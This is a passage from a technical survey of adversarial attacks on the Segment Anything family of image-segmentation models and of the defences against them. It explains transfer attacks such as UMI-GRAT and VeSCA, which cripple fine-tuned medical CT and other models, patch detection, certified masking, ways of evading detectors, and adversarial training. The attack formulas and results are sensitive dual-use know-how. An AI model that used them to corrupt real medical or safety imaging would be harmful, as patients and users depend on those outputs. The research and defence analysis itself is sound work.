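If the features of a mixture of two images have a similarity of 0.7 to those of the attacked image and 0.5 to those of the other, the feature dominance $fd$ is the difference, 0.2. An ordinary photograph mixed with other photographs should have an average $fd$ of about zero. During the attack, $fd$ fell with every step, so the steps that brought the attacked image's features closer to the target also made them less dominant in a mixture.

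They therefore added a second term, which falls as the dominance rises:

$$L = L_{\text{MSE}} + \lambda L_{\text{reg}}$$

Computing it with many competition images would be slow and require a collection of photographs. The final version instead uses a new random crop of the attacked photograph at each step.

| Attack made on ViT-B | ViT-L | ViT-H |
|---|---|---|
| Features only | 26.4% | 22.8% |
| With other photographs as competition | 29.5% | 25.9% |
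| With crops of the same photograph | 30.9% | 26.6% |
| With crops and smoothed gradients | 33.5% | 30.2% |

The extra term helps, but most of the success on ViT-B still does not transfer. Doubling the perturbation budget to 16/255 helps more, raising the success rate of the version with crops to 41.7% on ViT-L and 35.2% on ViT-H.

Even this small gain may be an overestimate, because Zheng and colleagues compared values of $\lambda$ by their results on ViT-L and ViT-H, the two models the attacker is assumed to have no access to. The term helps at $\lambda = 0.01$, but at 0.1 the scores drop to 14.2% and 13.3%, well below those of the attack without the term. A real attacker would have to guess the right value or tune it on a third model.

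They also don't report how much the masks of two unrelated photographs overlap for the same click. Some overlap is likely by chance, since both masks usually contain the clicked point, and it accounts for some of the 27 to 31%.

### Why a fine-tuned model inherits SAM's weaknesses

Developers who adapt SAM to a special task usually keep its image encoder, adjust it with their own data, and train a new mask decoder. Let $\phi$ be SAM's public encoder and $\phi' = \phi + h$ the private one, where $h$ stands for everything that fine-tuning changed. A perturbation then changes the private features by

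$$\phi'(x+\delta)-\phi'(x) = \big[\phi(x+\delta)-\phi(x)\big] + \big[h(x+\delta)-h(x)\big]$$

The attacker can compute the first bracketed term from the public weights and make it as large as possible. The private model is safe only if the second term happens to cancel it. If the first term has length 10 and the second has length 3, the remaining distortion is at least 7.

Common fine-tuning methods keep the second bracket small. Xia and colleagues attacked three kinds of model. The medical one uses LoRA, and those for shadows and camouflaged objects use adapters. Both techniques train small additional parts and normally leave the encoder's original weights unchanged. This reduces the computing time and data needed, but the private encoder still contains the public one.

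The attacker in this study has SAM's weights and the image to be altered, but has no access to the private model or its training data and doesn't know the model's task. The simplest approach is a feature attack on the public encoder, like Croce and Hein's. Xia and colleagues noted that the public encoder's gradient can point in the wrong direction for the private model. The gradient is a product with one factor for each of the encoder's many blocks, and fine-tuning changes every factor, so the errors compound.

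Their attack, UMI-GRAT, simulates these unknown changes with noise. Let $\Delta_i$ be the difference between the attacked and the clean features after block $i$ of $m$, and $\xi_i$ random noise. The attacker maximizes

$$L_{\text{GR}} = \Big\|\Delta_m + \frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{i=1}^{m-1}\xi_i\,\Delta_i\Big\|$$

The sum extends the simple attack on the final features by adding a randomly weighted share of the distortion in earlier blocks, so that the perturbation depends less on the public model's exact gradient.

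UMI-GRAT also starts from a prepared pattern instead of a blank one. Xia and colleagues computed it in seven passes over 20,000 images, half from ImageNet and half from SA-1B. For each image, they updated the current pattern separately with five ordinary attack steps and with the smallest change that distorted the features beyond a set threshold, then averaged the two results. For a new image, the attack adapts the pattern in one step and then takes ten steps of two colour levels each, within a budget of 10/255. This takes 0.36 seconds on a consumer graphics card, only slightly longer than the simple attack's 0.32.

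### Scans, shadows and camouflage

The table compares the two attacks with PGN, an older method that averages gradients over several samples. The Dice score measures the accuracy of organ outlines in CT scans, and a perfect score is 100. The shadow error rate averages the error rates on shadow and non-shadow pixels, so a model that marked no shadow would score 50%. The structure score measures results on camouflaged objects in the COD10K dataset, and a perfect score is 1.

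| Attack computed on SAM | CT scans: Dice | Shadows: error rate | Camouflage: structure score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.9 | 1.4% | 0.883 |
| Simple feature attack | 40.8 | 4.3% | 0.372 |
| PGN | 43.2 | 5.2% | 0.368 |
| UMI-GRAT | 5.2 | 12.5% | 0.360 |
| UMI-GRAT with PGN | 9.6 | 34.0% | 0.358 |

Even the simple attack halves the medical model's score, so an attacker doesn't need a sophisticated method to do damage. UMI-GRAT almost eliminates the correct organ outlines. Most of that effect comes from the random weights in the loss, which alone lower the Dice score to 6.3, while the prepared pattern alone lowers it only to 37.5.

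The shadow model's error rate increases ninefold to 12.5%, but the model still classifies most shadow and non-shadow pixels correctly. Only the combination with PGN brings the error rate near 50%, the rate of a useless model.

On camouflaged objects, the simple attack does almost as well as UMI-GRAT. Xia and colleagues attribute this to the images being natural photographs like the ones SAM was trained on. On these images, the simple attack distorted the private encoder's features nearly as much as the public encoder's, but on scans and shadows it distorted the private features much less.

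The study doesn't report how random noise of the same strength affects these models, and a CT model might be sensitive to any noise. But sensitivity to noise alone can't explain the strongest results, because the attacks all had the same perturbation budget and left Dice scores ranging from 3.5 to 43.

### Transfer between SAM's own sizes

Xia and colleagues also tested transfer between the three sizes of the original SAM, using 500 images from SA-1B. The table shows the mIoU after the attack, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack.

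| Surrogate and attack | ViT-B | ViT-L | ViT-H |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, simple | 5.2% | 24.1% | 35.0% |
| ViT-B, UMI-GRAT | 2.2% | 9.3% | 15.4% |
| ViT-L, simple | 21.1% | 4.0% | 25.1% |
| ViT-L, UMI-GRAT | 23.1% | 2.4% | 28.7% |
| ViT-H, simple | 29.4% | 24.7% | 6.5% |
| ViT-H, UMI-GRAT | 25.3% | 18.1% | 2.3% |

UMI-GRAT transfers best from ViT-B, the smallest encoder, and is slightly worse than the simple attack when it starts from ViT-L. Xia and colleagues don't explain why. They prepared the starting pattern on ViT-H, so if they reused it here, the attack from ViT-B to ViT-H wasn't a real black-box test. But then the attack from ViT-L should also have benefited, and it didn't.

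These scores look far worse for SAM than those in the UAD study, where a similar feature attack crafted on ViT-B left ViT-H with an mIoU of 0.774. The perturbation budget is slightly larger here (10/255 instead of 8/255), but the main reason is probably that Xia and colleagues ran SAM in automatic mode, where the filters described earlier make masks easier to eliminate.

### Searching for a region instead of a point

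Most attacks look for one perturbation that works well on the surrogate, but it may lie in a narrow region where only the surrogate fails. In *SAM Encoder Breach by Adversarial Simplicial Complex Triggers Downstream Model Failures*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2025) use their Vertex-Refining Simplicial Complex Attack (VeSCA) to search for a whole region of harmful perturbations. They reason that a large region is more likely to overlap with the weak regions of models descended from SAM.

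A simplex is the set of all mixtures of a few corner points, such as a triangle or a tetrahedron. Here each corner is an attacked version $x_m$ of the same photograph:

$$S = \Big\{\sum_m \omega_m x_m \;:\; \omega_m \ge 0,\ \sum_m \omega_m = 1\Big\}$$

If every corner is within the budget, every mixture of the corners is too. For example, if a colour value of 120 becomes 130, 112, 125 and 118 in four corners, a mixture with weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 gives 122.4. Like the four corner values, this is within 10 levels of the original.

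VeSCA builds the region in four stages:

1. It finds a first corner whose features are far from those of the clean image but close to the average features $\bar\phi$ of 40 images from SA-1B:

$$\max_{\delta}\ \|\phi(x+\delta)-\phi(x)\|_1 - \|\phi(x+\delta)-\bar\phi\|_1$$

2. It rotates and rearranges small patches of the result to get starting points for three more simplices.
3. It adds corners to each simplex one at a time until there are four. From the third corner on, it maximizes the average feature distortion over random mixtures plus a reward for the simplex's volume $V$:

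$$\max_{S}\ \mathbb{E}_{z\in S}\big[\|\phi(z)-\phi(x)\|_1\big] + \lambda \log V(S)$$

4. It draws a random mixture from the finished set and uses it as the attacked image.

Qin and colleagues tested the attack, with a perturbation budget of 10/255, on four kinds of system. Grounded-SAM pairs SAM with a separate detector that finds objects from text.

| Target and measure | No attack | Simple feature attack | Best earlier attack | VeSCA |
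|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shadows, error rate | 1.0% | 3.0% | 12.0% | 13.2% |
| Camouflage (CAMO dataset), structure score | 0.847 | 0.372 | 0.331 | 0.316 |
| Roads in satellite images, recall | 67.9% | 34.1% | 23.0% | 20.0% |
| Grounded-SAM, average precision | 51.3% | 42.1% | 32.3% | 28.9% |

The paper's headline improvement of 12.7% over earlier methods is a relative figure for roads alone, where recall fell to 20.0% instead of 23.0%. The other relative gains range from 1.2% to 10.6%. The paper includes no test on medical scans, where UMI-GRAT had its largest effect.

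The simplex geometry also seems to matter less than the attack's name implies. BSR, an older attack that shuffles and rotates blocks of the image, raised the shadow error rate to 5.0%. Adding the simplices raised it to 6.0%, and then pulling the features towards the 40 SA-1B images raised it to 11.5%. UMI-GRAT includes a similar step, which moves the image's features towards the average of natural photographs. A plausible reason this helps both attacks is that SAM's gradients are a better guide for images that resemble its training data.

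In the same comparison, an attack on the whole of SAM, including its mask decoder, raised the shadow error rate only from 1.0% to 1.4%. The shadow model has a retrained decoder, so any part of the perturbation that exploited SAM's original decoder was wasted.

Grounded-SAM kept more than half of its score. The detector that passes boxes to SAM is a different network, so the attack may have left many of those boxes intact.

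### Other open models and SAM 2 trackers

Other open models share SAM's problem. *From Pretrain to Pain* (2025) describes attacks that use only an open video encoder to mislead the systems built on it. *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack* (2026) describes an attack that steers classifiers built on public encoders towards a chosen output, even though the attacker doesn't know the classifiers' task. *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* (2026) notes that a company defending its model can't change how someone else trained the public encoder but has full control over the fine-tuning.

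The most detailed transfer results for SAM 2 come from *Distractors are the Real Enemy*, whose attack makes the model lose an object in a video or follow something else in the scene. One version of the attack adds the same perturbation, of at most 8/255, to every frame. The other changes only the first frame, in which the user marks the object, by at most 4/255. On the paper's 0-to-1 scale for tracking quality, the large SAM 2.1 model scores 0.836 without an attack.

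Perturbations made on one of five trackers and applied unchanged to the others lowered quality to between 0.447 and 0.642 when they altered every frame, and to between 0.076 and 0.192 when they altered only the first. The single-frame perturbation, despite being weaker, probably does more damage because its optimization concentrates on the frame that defines the object, and SAM 2 then carries the error forward in its memory.

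All five trackers use the large SAM 2.1 model and differ mainly in how they handle memory and motion. The test therefore shows more about weaknesses inherited from SAM 2.1 than about attacks on an unrelated model. The perturbations also transferred between the four sizes of SAM 2.1, which is better evidence that they don't depend on one set of weights. For SAM 3, Zhou and colleagues and *Universal Concept Disruption for SAM3 Image Segmentation* both report transfer to close relatives such as SAM 3.1.

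### What stands in the attacker's way

Different training data offers some protection, since the simple attack was less effective against the private encoders for scans and shadows. But UMI-GRAT overcame most of that protection on the CT model, so a company can't rely on its data being secret or unusual. Full retraining isn't a reliable defense either. The road model appears to be the only one in VeSCA's comparison whose developers had retrained every encoder weight, and it still lost about 70% of its recall.

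A different architecture is a larger obstacle. Even within the original SAM family, the simple attack left seven times as much overlap on ViT-H as on the ViT-B encoder it was made for. SEEM's different encoder may also have contributed to the UAD failure mentioned earlier. Developers who start from a less common encoder, or don't reveal which one they use, make it harder for an attacker to choose a surrogate.

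As with any digital perturbation, the attacker must also be able to alter the image. For a CT scan, that requires access to the hospital's files or to the software between the scanner and the model.

That software may also change the perturbation. CT scanners record far more than 256 levels of brightness, and a program selects the range that matters for a given organ before passing the image on. An attacker who doesn't know this range can't tell whether a change of ten levels will reach the model as ten levels, thirty or none. Neither UMI-GRAT's nor VeSCA's main experiments include unknown cropping, rescaling or compression between the attack and the model. The few images that disrupted Meta's online demo, described earlier, are not a substitute for such tests.

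## Why patches are easier to detect, and the limits of that claim

People easily notice a square of coloured noise in a photograph but usually miss a change of eight intensity levels per pixel. Zhang, Qiao and colleagues call patches "easily detectable" in the abstract and introduction of their robustness study. They use the claim to motivate testing faint perturbations too, and they don't list a detection test among their contributions. The claim is plausible, but it doesn't distinguish between detection by people and by software, which detect different things.

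On a print 15 cm wide, a patch covering 0.5% of a square picture is about 1 cm across. Anyone who examines the print will see it, but they may not recognize it as an attack, because streets and shops are full of stickers and posters. In many systems, nobody examines the images. A camera that records 30 frames per second produces about 2.6 million frames a day. If a program passes them straight to SAM, nobody has a chance to notice the patch.

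### How large each change is

Suppose colour values run from 0 to 1. If an attack changes $N$ values by a typical amount $c$, its Euclidean size is

$$\|\delta\|_2 = c\,\sqrt{N}$$

A patch replaces pixels with unrelated ones, so a reasonable estimate of its typical change to each value is about 0.4, the root-mean-square difference between two numbers picked at random between 0 and 1. The table compares such a patch with a perturbation that changes every value by 8/255, both on a 1,024×1,024 colour image.

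| | Patch, 0.5% of the image | Perturbation of 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Values changed | 15,729 | 3,145,728 |
| Typical change per value | 0.4 | 0.031 |
| Sum of all changes | about 6,300 | about 98,700 |
| Euclidean size | about 50 | about 56 |
| Euclidean size within one 50×50 window | about 35 | about 2.7 |

The patch and the faint perturbation have a similar Euclidean size, but the sum of changes is almost sixteen times as large for the faint perturbation. The patch is easier to find because its changes are all in one place and each is about 13 times as large.

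The last row matters most for software, because software often examines an image window by window. If the colour values in an ordinary window have a standard deviation of 0.1, the window's natural variation has a Euclidean size of about 9. The patch changes the window by much more than that, and the perturbation changes it by much less.

### Finding a patch and covering it

Tarchoun, Ben Khalifa and colleagues (2023), in *Jedi*, search for windows with unusually high entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the pixel values are. With $p_v$ for the share of pixels that have the value $v$, it is

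$$H = -\sum_v p_v \log_2 p_v$$

A window of sky with 16 equally common shades has an entropy of 4 bits. If all 256 values are equally common, the entropy reaches its maximum of 8 bits. Tarchoun and colleagues found that the mean entropy of adversarial patches was at least about 30% higher than that of natural images. When they trained a patch starting from a single colour, its entropy soon passed the average for natural images and came close to that of random noise. The patches against SAM began as noise and had no limit on their values, so they probably have high entropy too.

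Jedi marks windows whose entropy exceeds a threshold based on the image itself and on clean images from the same source. It discards scattered windows, because they mostly come from edges. A small neural network trained on patch shapes completes the patch's outline, and Jedi fills the area with colours from its surroundings.

Tarchoun and colleagues counted a patch as located if the IoU between its actual area and the area Jedi marked exceeded 0.5. Jedi located 87% of patches on ImageNet photographs, 91% on Pascal VOC and 93% on CASIA, an indoor dataset of people walking. On ImageNet, the patch lowered a classifier's accuracy from 74.1% to 39.3%, and Jedi raised it to 64.3%.

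Jing, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *PAD*, wanted a method that needs no examples of patches or clean images. They use two clues. One is that a patch has little to do with its surroundings. In a natural picture, the content of one window $A$ helps to predict that of its neighbour $B$, and the mutual information measures by how much:

$$I(A;B) = H(A) - H(A \mid B)$$

A patch should share little information with the windows around it. (As printed, their formula gives high scores to windows with high mutual information, the opposite of what they describe, so the program presumably inverts the scores.)

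The other clue is compression. A JPEG changes little when resaved at its previous quality and more when resaved at a different one. If an attacker pastes a patch from one source into a photograph from another, resaving the whole image at several qualities will alter the patch and the rest of the photograph by different amounts. For digital patches, this clue alone usually worked better than mutual information alone. Jing and colleagues expect it to be weaker for printed patches, because the camera compresses the patch together with the scene.

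PAD and Jedi were tested on patches made against object detectors, which draw boxes around people. The table shows the average results for Faster R-CNN, which has an average precision of 96.1% on clean images. In this test, a patch counts as located if the defence covers at least half of it.

| Type of patch | Precision, no defence | Jedi: patches located | Jedi: precision | PAD: patches located | PAD: precision |
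|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise (2 patches) | 28.2% | 25.0% | 94.2% | 100% | 96.3% |
| Printable (3) | 55.9% | 32.5% | 63.0% | 78.9% | 87.1% |
| Natural-looking (6) | 65.2% | 33.1% | 67.5% | 65.9% | 83.5% |

Jedi did far worse here than in its developers' own tests. Jing and colleagues adjusted its threshold for some of the patches but still blame it for the poor results, because setting it requires knowing the entropy of clean images and patches in advance. *Saliuitl Ensemble Salience Guided Recovery of Adversarial Patches against CNNs* (2025) similarly criticises patch defences that rely on one fixed threshold.

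Jedi restored nearly all of the precision lost to noise patches while locating only a quarter of them, so these patches must have been fragile. On another set of images, Jing and colleagues noticed that Jedi missed the patches but still weakened them by resizing the image. A high recovery rate therefore doesn't prove that a defence detected the patches.

PAD also reduced the attacks' success rate to 2.27% on APRICOT, a collection of 1,011 photographs of real scenes with printed patches. PAD's main experiments used existing patches, not ones designed to evade it.

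Researchers are still developing defenses against patches. *SpaNN* (2025) detects several patches in one image by examining the image at many thresholds. *STRAP-ViT* (2026) is designed for vision transformers, the type of network that SAM uses as its encoder. *PatchBlock* (2026) is designed for small devices with little computing power.

### SAM as part of the defence

PAD uses SAM itself, but only to supply sharp edges for a blurred map of suspicious areas. PAD makes the map by combining the two clues, then keeps the fifth of the image with the highest scores and removes isolated spots. SAM segments everything in the picture, without having to recognize a patch, and PAD blackens each region that lies more than half within the suspicious area.

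PAD's use of SAM works if the patch targets another model. If the patch targets SAM, SAM may fail to outline the region PAD needs, because PAD runs SAM on the attacked image before removing the patch. Jing and colleagues say that any segmentation model with similar abilities can replace SAM, so a defender could use one with a different encoder. A defender could also cover the suspicious area without refining its edges.

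SAM kept an mIoU of about 0.9 with 10% of the image covered, so covering a small area does little harm as long as it doesn't contain the object. Covering the wrong area is a bigger problem for segmentation than for object detection. PAD lowered the precision of three object detectors on clean images by at most 0.34 percentage points, but a detector can still draw a box around a person with a black spot on their coat, whereas a segmentation model may leave a hole in the mask, and a click on the spot may no longer select the person.

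Raising an alarm requires stronger evidence than repairing an image. *SpaNN* describes a version of Jedi that covers the suspicious area, runs the model again and reports an attack only if the output changes. With SAM, a program could compare the masks from before and after covering and raise an alarm if their overlap was low. The comparison would have to exclude the covered area, because any object there will lose part of its mask whether or not it was a patch.

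### Patches that look like ordinary objects

Attackers can use an image generator to make a patch resemble something natural, such as an animal printed on a shirt. People may see the patch without suspecting it, and detection software has weaker clues to identify it.

On INRIA, a collection of outdoor photographs of people, Jedi located 38.8% of natural-looking patches, while an older method that smooths high-contrast areas located 73.1%. Tarchoun and colleagues report an average detection rate of 90% for Jedi, which matches the mean of their other three tests. Including the INRIA test lowers the mean to 78%.

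PAD also does worse on such patches. For YOLOv5s, a faster object detector, the six natural-looking patches lowered average precision from 95.7% to 34.8%, and PAD raised it only to 62.9%. With the least detectable of the six, PAD raised precision from 36% to 42%.

Tarchoun and colleagues also tried to evade Jedi. They paused a patch's training at regular intervals to merge similar colours until its entropy fell below a limit. Patches with low entropy escaped detection more often, but their success rate against a classifier fell from 64% to 8%. The researchers suggest that an effective patch may need high entropy because it has to pack a lot of information into a small area.

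Their entropy measure can't establish that, because it depends only on how often each value occurs, not where. A black-and-white pattern never exceeds 1 bit by this measure, even though there are $2^{2500}$ possible 50×50 patterns. An attacker who optimized the arrangement of a few colours might do better than one who merges colours afterwards. SAM may also leave attackers room to use a weaker but larger pattern, since a patch covering 0.5% of the image removed almost the entire mask.

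### Masking with a guarantee

An attacker may find a patch that Jedi or PAD misses. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) introduced a masking procedure for image classifiers that comes with a proof. The defender doesn't have to find the patch but must assume a maximum size for it.

1. The program places a mask at each position of a grid, with masks large enough that at least one covers the whole patch wherever it is. It classifies every masked copy of the image.
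2. If all copies get the same label, the program returns it.
3. Otherwise, it takes each copy whose label differs from the majority and adds every mask from the grid as a second mask. If the second masks never change the label, the program returns that label.
4. If no copy passes this check, it returns the majority label.

If the classifier labels the clean image correctly under every possible pair of masks, the final label is correct whatever the patch looks like, even if the attacker knows the procedure. The mask that hides the patch gives the correct label, so the copies can't all agree on a wrong one. A copy with a wrong label must still show some of the patch. One of the second masks will hide it and restore the correct label, so this copy fails the check. A copy in which the first mask hides the patch always passes, because the second masks fall on an otherwise clean image.

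For an image $n$ pixels wide, a patch up to $p$ pixels wide and $k$ mask positions per side, the spacing $s$ and the mask width $m$ are

$$s = \left\lceil \frac{n-p+1}{k} \right\rceil, \qquad m = p + s - 1$$

A patch covering 2% of a 224×224 image is about 32 pixels wide. With six mask positions per side, the masks are 64 pixels wide and 33 pixels apart, so each of the 36 masks hides about 8% of the image. With only two positions per side, each mask is 128 pixels wide, and two of them together can hide 63% of the image, enough to change most classifications.

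On ImageNet, PatchCleanser classified 83.9% of clean images correctly. For 62.1% of images, it could guarantee a correct label against one square patch placed anywhere and covering up to 2% of the image. An attack on the remaining images may or may not succeed. The guarantee doesn't hold if the patch is larger than assumed, and several patches or other shapes require different masks. It also applies only to images with a known correct label, so for a new image, 62.1% is only an estimate of reliability.

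Tarchoun and colleagues compared Jedi and PatchCleanser on ImageNet with a ResNet-50 classifier. Under attack, Jedi reached 64.4% accuracy. PatchCleanser reached 57.0% with a 2×2 grid, and its guaranteed accuracy was only 4.9%. With a 6×6 grid it reached 64.0% but took about ten times as long as Jedi. *PatchDEMUX* (2025), which extends PatchCleanser to classifiers that give one image several labels, still calls it the best certified defence for single-label classifiers.

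The mask sizes look manageable for SAM. On a 1,024×1,024 image with a patch 72 pixels wide, using six mask positions along each side makes each mask 230 pixels wide. One mask hides 5% of the image, and a pair hides about 10%.

The harder problem is deciding when two results agree. A classifier can still label an image "dog" when a black square covers the dog's leg, but SAM's mask changes with every part of the dog that a square hides. If a square covers the click, SAM may select something else. A defender would have to tolerate some disagreement between masks, which would give an attacker some freedom. The procedure would also lose SAM's speed advantage, because each black square changes the image, so the encoder would have to run 36 times or more instead of once.

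A guarantee for segmentation can apply to each pixel separately. *Certified Defences Against Adversarial Patch Attacks on Semantic Segmentation* (2022) extends certification to models that label every pixel, using a method called demasked smoothing. The general principle of such guarantees is voting. Suppose a program makes $K$ copies of an image with different parts hidden, segments each one, and lets the copies vote on every pixel. If a patch of the assumed size is visible in at most $t$ copies, it can change at most $t$ votes. A pixel with $v$ votes for "object" on the clean image therefore stays in the mask whenever

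$$v - t > \frac{K}{2}$$

If a patch is visible in at most two of nine copies of an image, the other seven can outvote them. To ensure this wherever the patch is, at least seven copies must hide each part of the image. On average, each copy must therefore hide most of the image, and it will often hide the spot the user clicked. Guarantees for models with fixed classes don't carry over to SAM unless someone solves this problem.

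### No clean region to fall back on

Covering a patch works because the rest of the image is intact, but an attacker who perturbs every pixel leaves no intact region. In the earlier example, 3.1 million coordinated changes shifted one pixel's logit by 25 under the linear estimate. If the effect is spread evenly, hiding 5% of the image removes only 5% of the shift and leaves almost 24, and removing half of the shift would require hiding half of the image.

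A defender can instead look for statistical traces of the perturbation, or change the image slightly and check whether the model's output changes. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) tested ten such detectors, all for classifiers of small images. The first test used a strong attack that ignored the detector. In the second, the attacker could use the detector's weights, and in the third, the attacker had only a description of the detector.

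Some detectors worked against attacks that weren't designed to evade them. One ran the classifier 30 times with parts of the network randomly switched off and measured how much its answers varied. It caught 95% of attacked images on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. Two others were networks trained to recognize attacked images, and they caught 98% or more on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. On CIFAR-10, however, this type of detector had to flag 40% of clean images to catch 70% of attacked ones.

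Attackers who knew the detector defeated all ten. Carlini and Wagner treated "attacked" as one more class that the image must avoid. With $Z(x)_i$ for the classifier's score for class $i$ and $D(x)$ for the detector's score, which is positive if it reports an attack, they gave the extra class the score

$$G(x) = \big(D(x)+1\big)\cdot \max_i Z(x)_i$$

If $D(x)$ is positive, the extra class has the highest score. An ordinary attack that makes the combined system choose a wrong normal class therefore fools both the classifier and the detector. Against one of the detectors trained on handwritten digits, this attack succeeded every time and needed only about 10% more distortion.

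The detector with random switching at first still caught 60% of the images from this attack. Carlini and Wagner then defeated it too, using a loss that was easier to optimize. A failed adaptive attack may therefore only mean that the attacker chose a poor loss.

Keeping the detector's weights secret didn't help much either. Carlini and Wagner trained a copy of one detector on different data and attacked the copy. The resulting images fooled the original 98% of the time, with 4% more distortion than attacking an undefended model required.

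Other detectors relied on peculiarities of the data. One looked for differences between attacked and natural images in components that natural digits hardly use. These components corresponded to the border of the image, which is black in almost every MNIST digit, and the difference disappeared on CIFAR-10. Another detector assumed that attacked images are less typical of their class, but on CIFAR-10 the attacked version looked more typical than the original in 80% of cases.

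False alarms are a practical problem even when the attacker isn't trying to evade detection. Carlini and Wagner trained a detector that examines a network's inner layers, and their best version caught 81% of attacks but also flagged 28% of clean images. If one image in 1,000 contains an attack, a million images would produce 810 correct alarms and about 280,000 false ones. The patch detector *Jujutsu* (2021) caught over 97% of patches and flagged 0.67% of clean images, which would mean about 970 correct alarms and 6,700 false ones. The images, models and attacks differ between the two tests, but the gap is consistent with the claim that patches are easier to detect.

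### Comparing masks before and after a change

Newer detectors still rely on attacked images being more sensitive to changes than natural ones. *Deep learning models are vulnerable, but adversarial examples are even more vulnerable* (2025) proposes sliding a mask across the image and measuring how much the model's confidence varies. It also cites a detector that compares an image's entropy before and after reducing the number of colour levels.

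Reducing the number of pixel levels from 256 to 32 merges each group of eight neighbouring levels into one. A change of one level then disappears seven times out of eight, but a change of eight levels always moves the value into the next group. The reduction would therefore disrupt most of a perturbation of 1/255 but little of one that uses a full 8/255.

A program could check for an attack on SAM by changing the image and comparing the masks before and after. The change should disrupt an adversarial perturbation without altering the masks of clean images. The corruption tests by Zhang, Qiao and colleagues, in which SAM segmented everything in the image, suggest which changes are suitable. With pixelation, ViT-H had an mIoU of 0.947 at the mildest of five strengths and 0.884 at the strongest. With JPEG compression, its mIoU fell from 0.886 to 0.679 over the same range, and with zoom blur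 it was 0.510 even at the mildest strength. A large difference between masks would therefore be better evidence of an attack after pixelation than after strong compression or zoom blur.

Comparing SAM's masks from before and after a change to the image fails to detect an attack that survives the change, because SAM returns an equally wrong mask both times. Attackers who know which change the detector applies can prepare for it with Expectation over Transformation.

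### Detection is nearly as hard as resistance

Tramèr (2021) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that detection is closer in difficulty to robust classification than it seems, even though a detector doesn't have to find the right answer. Given a detector that either correctly classifies or rejects an image after any change up to a distance $\varepsilon$, one can build a classifier that resists any change up to $\varepsilon/2$.

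The construction is simple. If the detector accepts an image, the new classifier returns its label. If the detector rejects the image, the classifier searches all images within $\varepsilon/2$ for one that the detector accepts and returns that label. The search succeeds because the original clean image $x$ is within $\varepsilon/2$ of the attacked image $\hat x$. Whichever accepted image $x'$ it finds, the distance to the original is at most

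$$d(x,x') \le d(x,\hat x) + d(\hat x,x') \le \frac{\varepsilon}{2}+\frac{\varepsilon}{2} = \varepsilon$$

The detector is reliable within that distance, so the label of $x'$ is correct.

The search would take far too long to run, so the proof doesn't provide a usable classifier. Tramèr instead uses it to check whether detectors' claimed results are plausible. One detector claimed 75% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a Euclidean distance of 2.9. That implies an equally accurate, though slow, classifier at 1.45, where the best classifier known at the time reached only 30%. The results claimed for twelve of the fourteen detectors he examined implied such a breakthrough, though none of the developers had claimed one. He thinks it more likely that the developers had tested their detectors against weak attacks.

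Tramèr states the result for classification. It seems to extend to SAM with a fixed prompt if a mask counts as correct whenever its IoU with a reference exceeds a threshold, because the argument only requires that each answer be right or wrong. A claim to detect every perturbation of 8/255 against SAM would then imply a segmentation method that resists perturbations of 4/255, and would deserve as much scepticism as a claim to have such a method.

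The proof doesn't apply to patches, because it requires a distance that obeys the inequality above and patch size doesn't. Suppose two copies of an image each have one small patch, the first in the left corner and the second in the right. Each copy differs from the original by one small patch, but the copies differ from each other in both corners, and a single patch covering both would have to span the image. This removes one known obstacle to detecting patches but doesn't prove that detecting them is easy.

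### Perturbations that an attacker reuses

A faint perturbation can be easy to detect if the defender already knows it. Anyone who publishes a universal perturbation or uses it often gives defenders a chance to learn the pattern. A program can multiply each colour value of a new image by the corresponding value of the pattern $\delta$ and add up the results:

$$\langle x+\delta,\ \delta\rangle = \langle x,\delta\rangle + \|\delta\|_2^2$$

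If every value changes by 8/255, the last term is about 3,100. The first term would typically be about 11 if the image's own values, after subtracting their average, varied independently with a standard deviation of 0.2. Neighbouring pixels in a real photograph are correlated, so the margin is smaller in practice, but an invisible pattern would probably still be easy to detect.

A defender doesn't necessarily need the attacker's file to recover the pattern. Averaging 1,000 different photographs that carry the same pattern reduces the independent variation between scenes from 0.2 to about 0.006. This is a fifth of the perturbation's 0.031, so a rough copy of the pattern would begin to emerge.

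This method only catches perturbations that are reused across images. It fails if the attacker makes a new one for every image, or if cropping or resizing shifts the pattern out of alignment, although cropping or resizing may also weaken the attack.

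## Making the models more resistant

A segmentation model that outlines attacked images correctly doesn't need a detector in front of it. The usual way to build one is adversarial training, in which developers attack the model while training it and use the correct mask of each attacked image as the target. With $\theta$ for the weights that training changes, $p$ for the prompt and $Y$ for the correct mask, they look for

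$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,p,Y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta,\,p),\,Y\big)\Big]$$

Adversarial training perturbs images with an attack such as PGD, then trains the model on them in the usual way. A perturbation made for click prompts often fails when the prompt is a box, so a model trained only on click attacks may remain weak against an attacker who targets boxes.

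With ten PGD steps, each training image needs ten forward and backward passes through the encoder to make the perturbation, and an eleventh to update the weights. Training therefore takes about eleven times as much compute as usual. Freezing the encoder and training only the small mask decoder doesn't avoid this, because the attack still has to compute gradients through the encoder to reach the pixels. Developers can avoid most of this computation by preparing the attacked images once and reusing them, but then the model trains only on attacks against its original weights.

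Retraining the whole model on a small dataset also risks catastrophic forgetting, the loss of abilities the model already had. SAM learned from 1.1 billion masks, and few developers can repeat training on that scale with adversarial examples added.

### Robust SAM: adjusting 512 numbers

In *Robust SAM*, Long, Xu and colleagues (2025) tried to make SAM more resistant to attacks by changing very few of its weights. They began with an attack that works with both click and box prompts. (The similarly named RobustSAM, from 2024, is designed for degraded photographs, not attacks.)

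To find the features that both prompts depend on, they set each channel of SAM's image embedding to zero in turn and measured how much the mask changed. They kept the channels that ranked among the five most important for both clicks and boxes. With $C$ for these channels, the attack pulls each one towards the negative of its clean value:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \sum_{i\in C}\|\phi_i(x+\delta)+\phi_i(x)\|_2^2$$

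(The published update adds the gradient, which would increase this distance.) If the decoder's weights stayed the same, reversing a channel would reverse its contribution to every logit.

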